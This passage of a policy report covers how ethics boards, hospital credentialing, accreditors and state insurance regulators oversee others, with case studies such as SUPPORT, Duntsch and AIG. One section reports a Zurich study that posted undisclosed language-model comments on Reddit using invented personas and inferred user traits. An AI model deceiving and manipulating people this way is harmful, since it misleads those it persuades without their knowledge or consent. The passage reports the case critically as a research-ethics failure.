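The GAO also invented a board, registered it with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a protocol for trials involving invasive surgery, which the GAO turned away. HHS then accepted an assurance in which the fictitious device company named the fictitious board as its reviewer. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. The law required HHS to consider whether the boards named in an assurance were adequate, but it did not, and officials told the GAO that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

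The agencies acted once the GAO exposed the approving board. Koustas (2009), in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, identifies the board as Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. Coast agreed with the FDA to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and to halt enrollment in current ones, and it soon closed. Until then, researchers had named it as their reviewer in more than 70 federal assurances.

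### How closely the agencies watch

Fourteen years later the GAO examined the agencies that inspect the boards, the FDA and OHRP. About 2,300 boards were operating in the United States. From fiscal 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year, which reached roughly 13% of the organizations it oversees. Its inspectors looked at up to three protocols per inspection. OHRP's inspections are more thorough. Eight to ten people read the files of 30 to 50 studies and sit in on board meetings. But OHRP had three or four people working on compliance, and it averaged only seven inspections a year, which reached fewer than 1% of its boards.

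Only 4% of the FDA's inspections ended in its most serious finding. The usual failings in those cases were poor minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP, which counts any breach of the rules by a board, found one in 52% of its routine inspections. The two agencies use different thresholds, and OHRP completed only 29 routine inspections in twelve years, so neither figure is a good guide to boards in general. OHRP officials told the GAO that recent routine inspections had not turned up major systemic problems. The GAO replied that this might be because there were so few inspections.

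The agencies also rely partly on bad data when they choose whom to inspect. Boards report how many protocols they review, and OHRP does not verify the numbers. One organization with eight boards reported the combined total for each one, so it appeared to review eight times as many protocols as it did.

Neither agency has assessed whether boards protect people. HHS's inspector general recommended in 1998 that the department work out how to measure this, and others have repeated the advice. This is hard to measure because a volunteer's safety also depends on the researchers, the sponsor and the hospital, and an injury doesn't prove that the board was careless. Nine of the eleven boards the GAO studied collected performance data, but mostly on measures such as speed, volume and customer satisfaction. While revising the Common Rule, HHS and other agencies proposed a federal database of harms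 to research subjects, which OHRP officials thought might have allowed comparisons between boards. The agencies dropped the proposal after many commenters objected that data from such varied studies would not support general conclusions.

The GAO suggested several substitutes, including peer audits and mock protocols with known ethical problems. A mock protocol is essentially the GAO's 2009 test done openly, and is the closest equivalent to sending every hospital the same made-up patient to run through its sepsis alert.

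### Twenty-three boards and one consent form

Boards can also agree and be wrong together. Whether they were in the SUPPORT trial is still in dispute.

Doctors have known since the 1950s that too much oxygen can give premature infants retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind them. Too little may harm the brain or kill. From 2004 to 2009, doctors at about 22 hospitals enrolled some 1,300 very premature infants and randomly assigned each to a lower range of blood oxygen (85–89%) or a higher one (91–95%). Normal care at these hospitals was supposed to keep infants between 85% and 95%. At least 23 IRBs reviewed the trial.

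The hospitals based their consent forms on a template that assured parents that all the treatments were standard care and that there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which led this part of the trial, the form mentioned that lower oxygen might reduce cases of severe eye disease. The only risk it listed for the oxygen part of the trial was that the sensor might hurt the baby's skin.

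The researchers reported in 2010 that 8.6% of surviving infants in the low-oxygen group had developed severe eye disease, compared with 17.9% in the high-oxygen group. But 19.9% of the low-oxygen group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% of the high-oxygen group. That December, the safety monitors of SUPPORT and similar trials abroad agreed to combine records on 3,631 infants, without a regulator requiring it. They found a clearer survival advantage for higher oxygen, so the British and Australian trials stopped early.

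OHRP's inquiry began with an email it received in May 2011, according to the HHS inspector general. In March 2013 OHRP told Alabama that its form had broken the Common Rule by leaving out the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. OHRP had also collected the forms approved by 23 boards, and in a letter published by HHS it reported similar problems with all of them.

Many researchers and ethicists thought OHRP was wrong. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the trial, defended the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with other senior NIH staff. So did the journal's editor. The defenders argued that both ranges lay within the range doctors already used, so the trial added no foreseeable risk. *Comparative effectiveness research* reports that when the trial began, the evidence showed no difference in survival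 within that range. Relias Media's *Controversy stimulates informed consent debate* recounts that a group of bioethicists asked OHRP to withdraw its finding. Some researchers had even argued that a trial like this one hardly needed parents' consent at all.

In a second letter that June, OHRP (2013) accepted that the trial's design was ethical and that recent studies had not shown more deaths at lower oxygen. But it said that concern about such deaths was a central reason for running the trial, and that joining could change an infant's care. Doctors at one participating hospital normally kept infants' oxygen saturation between 88% and 94%. An infant who joined the trial there had a more than 25% chance of being kept at 85–88%, which would otherwise have been unlikely. OHRP also quoted the consent form from a sister trial in New Zealand, which warned parents that too little oxygen for long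 periods might make the baby less likely to survive. The New Zealand researchers disclosed this risk in 2005, years before the results were known.

Later evidence supports OHRP on the facts about usual care. In *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016) compared the trial with published accounts of hospital practice. Hospitals that let oxygen fall to the mid-80s almost always also allowed it to rise to 92% or more, and in practice infants' levels were near the top of the range. The trial's low range was therefore not a form of care that infants elsewhere were getting. Of the 22 consent forms the team obtained, 20 presented the ranges as standard or as a desired approach in some units. Two of the paper's six authors work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had publicly attacked the trial, but the surveys of hospital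 practice come from other researchers.

If OHRP was right, 23 boards reading the same protocol did no better than one would have. They had the information, since the protocol discussed the danger of restricting oxygen. They probably all missed the problem because they started from the same template and the same belief that anything within the standard range was safe. Local knowledge didn't help much either. The hospital that aimed for 88–94% said so on its consent form, a detail a distant reviewer could easily have missed, but its board did not ask what that meant for babies in the trial. The problem came out only after an outside complaint, when an office with the power to demand all the forms compared them.

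The central office then failed to give boards timely guidance. In June 2013 it suspended action against Alabama and promised prompt guidance on which risks researchers must disclose in trials of standard treatments. It published a draft in 2014. In May 2025 it closed the case without a penalty and apologized for the delay. Its letter, which HHS has posted, cites the draft guidance but no final version. By then, boards had gone twelve years without a settled answer to the question on which OHRP had faulted them.

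### From many boards to one

Researchers had long complained that sending one study to dozens of boards wasted months and produced contradictory demands. In 2016 NIH announced that it would expect a single board to review each study it funded at several U.S. sites, and the policy took effect in January 2018. Since January 2020, a revised Common Rule has required single-board review for most federally funded research involving more than one institution, with exceptions such as when tribal law requires a separate review.

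Institutions could have shared boards before this, but few did. Carolinas HealthCare System, a large hospital network, gave one reason in a 2010 letter to OHRP. OHRP held hospitals responsible even for the work of outside boards, so the network's executives expected hospitals to be reluctant to answer for those boards' decisions.

An analysis cited in Dove (2019), *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*, found that 60% of those who commented on the mandate opposed it. Opponents feared losing local knowledge and clear accountability, and they expected long negotiations over agreements between sites. Dove supports the rule, partly because he accepts that repeated review gives volunteers no extra protection. That is plausible, and SUPPORT is some evidence for it, but nobody has a good measure of protection to test it with.

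The evidence on speed is better. IFP reports that in a trial of flu vaccines for people with heart disease, sites that accepted a central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for the others. Some sites still did parts of their own review, and the new process cost them more at first. Faster approval helps patients waiting for treatments, but it isn't evidence that a single board catches as many problems as the local boards did.

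Dove's own research in Britain is more relevant to quality. British health-service committees are mostly regional, and since 2004 one committee's opinion has been valid across the country. He found that the committees work in much the same way, and he attributes this largely to the national service that runs them and tries to make their procedures consistent. American boards have no equivalent service. He doubts that the United States has either the central structure or the support among researchers and institutions to get the same result.

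In the United States, the single board is often a private company. Independent boards' share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, some backed by private equity, reduced the number of these boards. IFP wants to let university researchers choose any compliant board and expects competition to improve service. Researchers who can choose and pay their reviewer may also look for a lenient one. In the GAO's figures, independent boards received the FDA's most serious finding in 7% of inspections, compared with 4% overall. The GAO also found that institutions relying on an outside board had no way to assess how well it protects people.

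A single board's decision to correct or approve a bad consent form applies at every site, so the quality of that board and of the agencies checking it matters more than before.

### OHRP since 2025

Those agencies have not grown to match. In December 2025 HHS told the GAO that staff cuts at OHRP had slowed the office's work on correcting the registration data and would affect its plans to decide how many inspections it needs. The GAO had recommended both steps in 2023, and both recommendations were still open. OHRP was also building a tool to combine its own records with NIH funding data and look for patterns in complaints and reported problems, which would be a modest form of pooling.

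The FDA has done more. In a review, it found that independent boards handled about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. Inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the agency can do. It therefore plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years and has set no schedule for the rest.

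The GAO closed its recommendation on measuring the boards' effectiveness because HHS had consulted experts, although the department adopted no new measure. Much of the advice came from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, a panel of outside experts that discussed the subject in 2023. HHS disbanded the committee in the spring of 2025.

### An ethics committee that could only advise

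American boards can at least stop a study, but the University of Zurich committee that reviewed an experiment with AI in 2024 had no power to stop it.

The researchers tested whether comments written by a language model could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 such comments without telling anyone on the forum. Some were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

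According to the university, the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences called the study exceptionally challenging beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not disclose theirs. The committee's recommendations were not legally binding, and the researchers were responsible for the study.

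The researchers wrote in a draft paper that users never raised the possibility during the study that AI had written the comments, though Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, when the researchers told them, and made it public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before such experiments begin.

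## Hospital credentialing and accreditation: when findings do not travel

In the GAO's 2009 test, the two ethics boards that rejected a dangerous study had no routine way to warn the one that approved it. Hospitals have long had the same problem with dangerous doctors, who can resign from one hospital and apply to another. Congress tried to solve this in 1986 with a national register, so medicine has decades of experience with local reviewers who are supposed to share what they find.

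### How a hospital vets a doctor

A state licence allows a doctor to practise medicine, but each hospital decides whether to let that doctor work there. The hospital's credentialing staff confirm the applicant's licence and training directly with the licensing board, medical school and residency program. This step should catch a forged licence like the one in the GAO's test. The staff also ask for references from doctors who have worked with the applicant, look into malpractice claims, and search the National Practitioner Data Bank, the register that Congress created.

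Doctors already on the staff then recommend which procedures the newcomer may perform, and the hospital's governing board approves the list. These permissions, called privileges, can be specific enough that a neurosurgeon might be allowed to perform spinal fusions but not to remove brain tumours. A hospital that needs someone quickly can grant temporary privileges before it has finished checking their credentials.

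Once the doctor starts work, colleagues watch or review some of the early cases. If a patient dies unexpectedly or a nurse complains, a committee of doctors examines the records, a process called peer review. The committee can clear the doctor, require training or supervision, or recommend that the hospital suspend or revoke privileges. The hospital also regularly reviews each doctor's results, including infections and repeat operations, and the doctor has to apply for privileges again every two or three years.

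State laws generally keep peer review records confidential so that doctors will speak frankly about each other. This also makes it harder for a doctor's next hospital to learn what the review committee found.

### Christopher Duntsch

Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon, moved to Dallas in late 2010 after training in Memphis. Baylor Regional Medical Center of Plano granted him surgical privileges in November 2011, according to the Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. ProPublica reported in 2018 that his residency program had once sent him to a program for impaired doctors, but that his supervisors still gave him good references.

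Several of Duntsch's operations at Baylor went badly wrong. In February 2012 he operated on his roommate and closest friend, who came out of surgery a quadriplegic. Baylor kept Duntsch out of the operating room for a few weeks while it reviewed the case, then let him return. In March a woman bled to death after he performed a fairly routine back operation.

Duntsch left the next month with a letter from Baylor stating that there had been "no summary or administrative restrictions or suspensions" of his privileges and that the hospital had closed all its investigations. The Dallas Morning News quoted the letter in *Plano’s Baylor hospital faces hard questions after claims against former neurosurgeon*. James Girards, a lawyer and outspoken critic of Baylor, dates it to April 20, 2012, and argues that hospitals use such letters to pass a problem doctor on to somebody else.

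Baylor did not report Christopher Duntsch to the National Practitioner Data Bank. ProPublica concluded that it had no duty to, because his time away from surgery had lasted less than 31 days and his departure counted as voluntary. *Dr. Christopher Duntsch aka Dr. Death, Part III of IV*, an online account of the case, calls it a common misperception that resigning always avoids a report. A hospital must report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation, or in return for the hospital not investigating. Baylor's statement that it had closed its investigations was therefore important to whether it had to report him.

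In July 2012 Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges. Within days one of his patients had died and another, Mary Efurd, had lost much of the use of her legs. The hospital stopped him from operating after less than a week. Robert Henderson, the surgeon who tried to repair Efurd's spine, found hardware in the muscle instead of the bone and reported Duntsch to the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Randall Kirby, a surgeon who had worked with Duntsch at Baylor, also pressed for action. According to *Dr. Death Part IV, NAMSS Panel Input and Final Series Summary*, which draws on a lawyer's presentation to hospital credentialing staff, doctors and lawyers begged hospitals by phone to take away his privileges. But he kept getting privileges, and in June 2013 he left a sponge in another patient's throat.

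The board suspended his licence later that month, about eleven months after Henderson's complaint, and later revoked it. In its suspension order, quoted by DecisionHealth, the board found that he posed "a continuing threat to the public welfare". In 2017 a Dallas jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he became the first doctor to receive a life sentence for his conduct in practice, according to Relias Media's *‘Dr. Death’ Case Holds Lessons for Risk Managers, Hospitals*. The article reports that he critically injured dozens of patients.

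The four questions have unusually clear answers in this case. Baylor could have seen the danger, since the injuries happened in its own operating rooms within a few months. Its staff did see it within weeks, and surgeons at Dallas Medical Center saw it within days. The local reviewers had enough evidence, but Baylor's finding did not reach the other places at risk, so it did not protect the next hospital's patients. A hospital that searched the Data Bank in the summer of 2012 would have found nothing from Baylor, and one that read Baylor's letter would have been reassured.

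### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Congress created the Data Bank through the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 because it was worried about incompetent doctors moving from state to state without anyone learning of their record. The register opened in 1990 under the Department of Health and Human Services. Insurers report malpractice payments to it, state boards report discipline, and hospitals report any action over a doctor's competence or conduct that restricts privileges for more than 30 days. A hospital must search it when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards. Hospitals can also enrol their doctors for continuous monitoring, which alerts them when a new report arrives. The public can't look up doctors in it by name.

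The same law encourages candour by protecting doctors who take part in fair peer review from most lawsuits for damages. A hospital that fails to report can lose that protection for three years.

Hospitals have sent the register far fewer reports than predicted. HHS's inspector general found in 1995 that about three quarters of hospitals had reported nothing in roughly the first three years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported in 2009 that nearly half had never reported an action against a doctor's privileges by the end of 2007. Hospitals had sent in about 650 such reports a year on average, although the federal government had predicted 5,000 and the health care industry 10,000. The predictions were guesses, and a small rural hospital with a dozen doctors may well go many years without a case. But it is hard to believe that in seventeen years nearly half the country's hospitals had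 no doctor who deserved a restriction of more than 30 days.

A hospital can legally avoid reporting a doctor in several ways. It can suspend the doctor for 30 days or fewer, arrange a leave of absence, or require extra training that leaves the doctor's privileges intact. It can also let the doctor resign before it formally opens an investigation. These arrangements are sometimes fair to the doctor, who may have had one bad month, and they appeal to the hospital because a doctor facing a permanent federal record has a strong reason to hire a lawyer. Relias Media notes that critics of the Duntsch case want hospitals to be required to report concerns about a doctor's performance, which would leave less room for negotiation.

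The Data Bank made it possible to share findings about doctors, but each hospital still decided whether its concerns became a finding. A central register can therefore hold only what local bodies choose, or are legally required, to record.

### Who inspects the hospitals

Outside inspectors also check whether hospitals vet their doctors properly. To receive money from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, a hospital must meet conditions set by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) on matters such as nursing, infection control, fire safety and the medical staff. A hospital can show that it meets them through an inspection by its state's survey agency, or it can pay a private accreditor, the largest of which is the Joint Commission. If CMS has approved the accreditor's program, it treats the accredited hospital as meeting the conditions, which is called "deemed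 status". This is a fairly pure form of delegation, since accreditors may add requirements but may not fall below the federal ones.

In fiscal 2021 about 3,500 hospitals had deemed status, more than 2,900 of them through the Joint Commission, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). Accreditors must reinspect hospitals without notice at least every three years. They rarely deny accreditation outright. The Joint Commission reported 913 hospital inspections and four denials that year. A hospital can usually keep its accreditation by correcting the problems inspectors find.

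For decades CMS checked the accreditors by repeating some of their inspections. A state team inspected a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then looked at whether the accreditor had noted each serious deficiency the state team found, meaning each failure to meet a federal condition. A hospital with such a deficiency lost its deemed status and came under state supervision until it had fixed the problem.

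GAO's *Medicare* (2004) used repeat inspections by state teams to judge the Joint Commission. The teams found serious deficiencies in 157 of 500 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them in 123 of those. More than half of the deficiencies it missed concerned the building, such as exits without emergency lighting, but it also missed 80 of the 134 that concerned patient care. At one Texas hospital, the state team found that staff had given medicines without a doctor's order and had given an unexplained double dose of narcotics to a patient who later died. The Joint Commission missed only one deficiency in ten under the condition that covers the medical staff.

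The Joint Commission called the report misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the most important fact was that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. The figure is accurate, with 241 deficiencies among about 11,000 conditions checked, but it shows that the hospitals were mostly sound, not that the accreditor noticed when they weren't. The Joint Commission's argument about timing was better, since a hospital can deteriorate in 60 days, though CMS had tried to allow for this by counting only deficiencies that had probably existed at the time of the accreditor's visit.

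Later results were no better.

| Period | Accredited hospitals inspected again | State team found serious deficiencies | Accreditor had missed them | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2000–2002, Joint Commission only (GAO) | 500 | 157 | 123 | 78% |
| Fiscal 2019, all accreditors (CMS) | 99 | 48 | 42 | 88% |
| October 2019 to March 2020, all accreditors (CMS) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 95% |

CMS reports a lower figure, the "disparity rate", which was 42% for fiscal 2019. It divides the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency by the number inspected. The GAO objected to this measure because it falls when fewer hospitals have problems, even if the accreditor misses the same share of them. CMS warns that the samples are small and that an accreditor gets no credit for finding three deficiencies out of four. Even so, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency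 at most of the accredited hospitals that had any.

These are the latest figures because CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020, when the pandemic began, and has now decided not to resume them. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), which takes effect in June 2027, replaces them with government observers who accompany the accreditor's inspectors and score whether they examine everything they should. The rule also limits the consulting that accreditors sell to the hospitals they inspect. CMS argues that a second full inspection burdens hospitals and compares them at two different times. Most commenters on the proposal agreed, though many comments came from people with an interest in fewer inspections.

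Direct observation revealed things that a repeat inspection could not. In a pilot of 30 visits, observers saw some accreditors work through yes-or-no checklists, keep to a timetable whatever they found, and accept a hospital's word without checking. But at the 11 hospitals in the pilot, the average gap between what inspectors should have examined and what they did examine was only 10%. In roughly the same period, blind repeat inspections found a missed deficiency at 42% of hospitals. Inspectors can examine everything they are supposed to and still miss a deficiency. Observation may also change how inspectors behave, which was one reason the GAO doubted the Joint Commission's own trial of a new method in 2004. CMS says it looked for signs that accreditors sent their best teams to observed visits and found none.

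Findings also sometimes fail to pass between government and the accreditors. In 2011 the GAO reported that state agencies had inspected long-term care hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission more than 1,000 times over five years in response to complaints. CMS had told its regional offices to send the results to the Joint Commission, but the offices did not always do so.

### Whether accreditation makes patients safer

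Missed deficiencies matter most if they harm patients. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. It covered about 4.2 million Medicare admissions of people aged 65 or over, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for how ill the patients were.

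Among medical patients, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors. A newer study of 1,043 large hospitals, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026), likewise found a difference between two accreditors on only one of 24 measures.

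Other research is more favorable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed studies from several countries, including 24 that examined patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. But some of the positive studies compared hospitals that complied well with their accreditor's standards to hospitals that complied poorly. These studies suggest that following the standards helps patients, or that well-run hospitals both follow standards and have better patient outcomes. They provide less evidence about whether an accreditor's visit makes a hospital follow the standards.

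The result from Lam and colleagues gives some support to private checking, since patients at accredited hospitals fared about as well as those at hospitals the states inspected. But accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, and no adjustment removes such differences entirely. Death rates also don't reflect some safety failures, such as missing emergency lights, unless there is a fire. More important for central oversight, both groups of hospitals worked under the same federal conditions and could lose Medicare funding if they failed to meet them. The study therefore compares two ways of applying a central standard and includes no hospitals without one.

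### Slow boards and quick colleagues

Duntsch's colleagues recognized the danger long before the state did, which is a fair argument for local review. Henderson saw it in one operation and complained to the Texas Medical Board, which could bar a surgeon from every hospital in the state by suspending a licence. The board took most of a year to act, and Duntsch kept operating in the meantime. A central body usually learns of a problem second-hand, has to prove its case, and may not have the staff to act quickly.

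Part of the delay came from the law. Texas Observer argues that the legislature had committed Texas to a free-market system in which little restrained doctors besides their consciences and colleagues. *What Happens When Doctors Aren't Held Accountable*, from a law firm, says that doctors, patients and lawyers had warned the board, but that changes to state law had limited what it could do. Law firms that sue doctors have an interest in this argument, though the board's slowness is not in dispute. When the board did act, it stopped Duntsch at every hospital in Texas on the same day, whereas before that each hospital had to stop him separately, usually after he had hurt someone there.

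State inspectors are no more uniform than local committees. In 1979 the GAO judged state inspections less reliable than the Joint Commission's. Between 2000 and 2002, state teams in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of the accredited hospitals they inspected, while teams in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10% and Louisiana's found none. These differences could be seen only because all the states reported to one federal agency in the same form.

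### Licensing a model like a doctor

Some people want to regulate clinical AI as if it were a clinician. Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed something like this in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in late 2025, because medical device rules suit software with one narrow use better than software that can answer almost any medical question. Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the FDA has cleared it and the state allows it. Utah began a trial in January 2026 in which AI renews some routine prescriptions.

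Dividing the work between licensing and each hospital's own credentialing has advantages for AI. A licensing body could test a model once, thoroughly, for design flaws, such as the sepsis alert that treats a missing blood test as normal. Each hospital would then check that the tool worked with its own laboratory and patients. Clinicians could review every output during a trial period, much as colleagues supervise a new doctor's first cases.

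Reporting is harder to copy for AI. Duntsch could operate in only one place at a time, so a warning sent in April 2012 would have protected all his later patients. But by the time one hospital finds a fault in the sepsis alert, the other 199 are already using it. A register that hospitals consult when they buy a tool, or every two years, would reach them too late. An AI register would have to send alerts automatically, as the Data Bank does for hospitals that sign up for monitoring. Each report would also have to identify the model's version and settings, because a vendor can change a model overnight.

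The Data Bank's history also suggests that the duty to report should not depend on a formal suspension. A hospital that loses confidence in a tool can instead let the contract lapse or raise the alarm threshold so that the alarm rarely sounds. If only formal suspensions of more than 30 days counted, the register would miss most of these decisions. A better trigger would be the fault itself or the reason for switching the tool off. Hospitals that report vendors would probably want the kind of legal protection that the 1986 law gives peer reviewers.

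Peer review may work less well for software than for surgeons. Henderson discovered what Duntsch had done by reopening the patient's back. If software gives a septic patient a low risk score and the doctor never suspected sepsis, nobody has a reason to look again. If the patient dies, the committee will probably ask what the doctor missed before it considers the software.

If accreditors such as the Joint Commission, which has an AI certification in 2026, start vouching for hospitals' own AI checks, someone will have to measure how much the accreditors miss. CMS knew this for hospital inspections only because it paid state teams to reinspect hospitals without seeing the accreditors' results.

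## State insurance regulation: fifty regulators and shared machinery

State insurance regulators, unlike ethics boards and hospital accreditors, work without a federal rulebook. For eighty years the states have written most of the rules for insurers, inspected the companies and taken over failing ones, with no federal insurance regulator above them.

### How Congress gave insurance to the states

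From 1869 the Supreme Court held that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left insurance regulation to the states. The Justice Department later prosecuted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, a group of nearly 200 fire insurers, for fixing premiums in six southern states and boycotting companies that would not join. In June 1944 the Court ruled 4–3 that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce and that federal antitrust law applied to it. Nobody knew how many state insurance laws and taxes would survive, and state commissioners and much of the industry asked Congress to step in.

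Congress responded in March 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Under the Act, a federal law does not override a state's insurance law unless it deals specifically with insurance. Federal antitrust law applies to insurers only where the states don't regulate them, although boycotts remain illegal everywhere. This gave states a strong reason to regulate, because insurers in a state that didn't would be exposed to federal antitrust lawsuits. Congress gave the states about three years to act, and nearly every state soon had a law on insurance rates.

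This went further than delegation, since Congress kept no standard for the states to apply. But Congress told the states it expected them to regulate, and it can take the authority back at any time. It has done so in places, such as in a 1974 employee benefits law that largely exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their workers' medical bills directly.

### What the states built in common

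State regulators founded what is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) in 1871. Its members are the chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC drafts model laws, which take effect only in states that adopt them, and it can't fine companies.

The NAIC's data are probably more important. Insurers file detailed accounts in a standard form, and NAIC analysts calculate the same ratios for each company and flag unusual ones. Experienced regulators from several states then discuss the flagged insurers that sell nationally and ask each insurer's home state what it is doing about the problem. The states therefore pool their oversight through a system that their own regulators run.

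An insurer's home state takes the lead in checking whether the insurer can pay its claims. Other states mostly rely on that state's examinations instead of conducting their own. This avoids much duplication, but a customer in Ohio may depend on Delaware's regulator if the insurer is based there.

If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its customers' claims up to a limit, commonly $300,000 for a life insurance death benefit. The NAIC drafted model laws for these funds in 1969 and 1970, while Congress was considering a federal fund. Most state funds hold little money in advance. After a failure, they charge the surviving insurers in the state in proportion to the premiums each collects. Each fund mainly covers its own state's residents, so if a company that sells across the country fails because one state supervised it carelessly, insurers in the other states bear much of the cost.

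This problem became expensive in the 1980s, when Mission Insurance in California, Transit Casualty in Missouri and Integrity Insurance in New Jersey collapsed within a few years. Transit had let outside agents write policies in its name with little control over what they sold. A House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, investigated these failures and that of Anglo-American in Louisiana, and published *Failed Promises* in February 1990. The report described underpriced policies, reinsurance that never paid and false reports to regulators. It also criticized the regulators for examining companies too rarely, relying on unverified figures and coordinating poorly. Dingell later proposed a federal solvency regulator.

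The NAIC had adopted minimum standards for state insurance departments in June 1989, while the subcommittee was still investigating, and it began accrediting departments against them the next year. Reviewers from outside the state check whether a department has the required laws, enough qualified staff, and a record of examining insurers and acting on what it finds. A full review takes place every five years, with shorter annual reviews in between. If a department loses accreditation, other states may refuse to rely on its examinations. Insurers based there may then face duplicate inspections, which gives them a reason to lobby their own legislature. In the early 1990s the NAIC also introduced risk-based capital, a formula that bases the amount of money an insurer must hold on the risks of its investments and policies. If an insurer falls far enough below the required amount, the regulator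 has to take control of it.

The GAO told Congress in 1991 that the NAIC lacked the authority to make states comply. New York, one of the most important insurance states, lost its accreditation in 1993 because its legislature had not passed the required laws, and did not regain it for years. But all fifty states are accredited today, and Congress never created the federal regulator Dingell proposed.

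It is unclear how much of this the states would have done without federal pressure. They drafted the guaranty funds while a federal fund was under discussion, and they started accreditation while a powerful congressman was investigating them. Fear of losing their authority probably pushed them to do some of what a central regulator would otherwise have ordered. Other local checkers, such as hospital AI committees, have no similar authority to lose.

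### AIG in 2008

The financial crisis tested state regulators and a federal supervisor at the same company. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend American International Group (AIG), then the country's largest insurance group, up to $85 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy. The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Two separate AIG operations had lost huge sums on mortgages.

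AIG Financial Products was a subsidiary of the insurer AIG, run mainly from Connecticut and London. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to pay if a bond or similar asset defaults. Many of its swaps covered investments built from home loans. As those investments lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, the contracts obliged AIG to hand over more and more cash. No state insurance department supervised the subsidiary. Because AIG owned a savings bank, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings and loan institutions, supervised the whole group. Scott Polakoff, the office's acting director, told the Senate in March 2009 that it should have acted sooner to stop the company from writing these swaps.

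The other losses came from AIG's life insurers, which the states did regulate, with Texas in the lead. These companies lent out their securities and took cash as collateral. A lender normally keeps such cash in safe, short-term investments, because the borrower can return the securities and ask for the money at any time. AIG put most of it into mortgage-backed securities that it couldn't sell quickly. In the second half of September 2008, borrowers asked for about $24 billion back.

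In *AIG in Hindsight* (2015), Robert McDonald and Anna Paulson estimate that AIG lost at least $21 billion on securities lending and more than $30 billion on the swaps, and they conclude that the lending losses threatened the life insurers' solvency. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, defended the states before Congress, arguing that the swaps unit had caused the crisis and that the lending program would have been manageable without it. State regulators had noticed the program's risks and begun pressing AIG to shrink it before September 2008. Dinallo was probably right that the parent company's troubles set off the run, but the life insurers' mortgage losses were real, and the states had let the program grow to tens of billions of dollars before acting.

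AIG ran its securities lending as one pool for about a dozen insurers with several home states, so a regulator who looked only at the company in its own state saw only part of the pool. The federal supervisor had authority over the whole group and a better view of it, but still let the credit default swaps accumulate. AIG's policyholders were paid, but only after a federal rescue, so it is unknown whether the guaranty funds could have coped.

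Afterwards, the states made insurers report how they invest the cash from securities lending and began to examine each insurance group more closely as a whole. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010 and created a Federal Insurance Office, which can gather information but does not supervise insurers. The Federal Reserve supervised AIG as a risk to the financial system from 2013 until 2017.

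### Shopping for a regulator

When regulators differ, a company can look for the most lenient one. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, and the best-known study of it in American insurance is *Shadow Insurance* (2016), by Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo.

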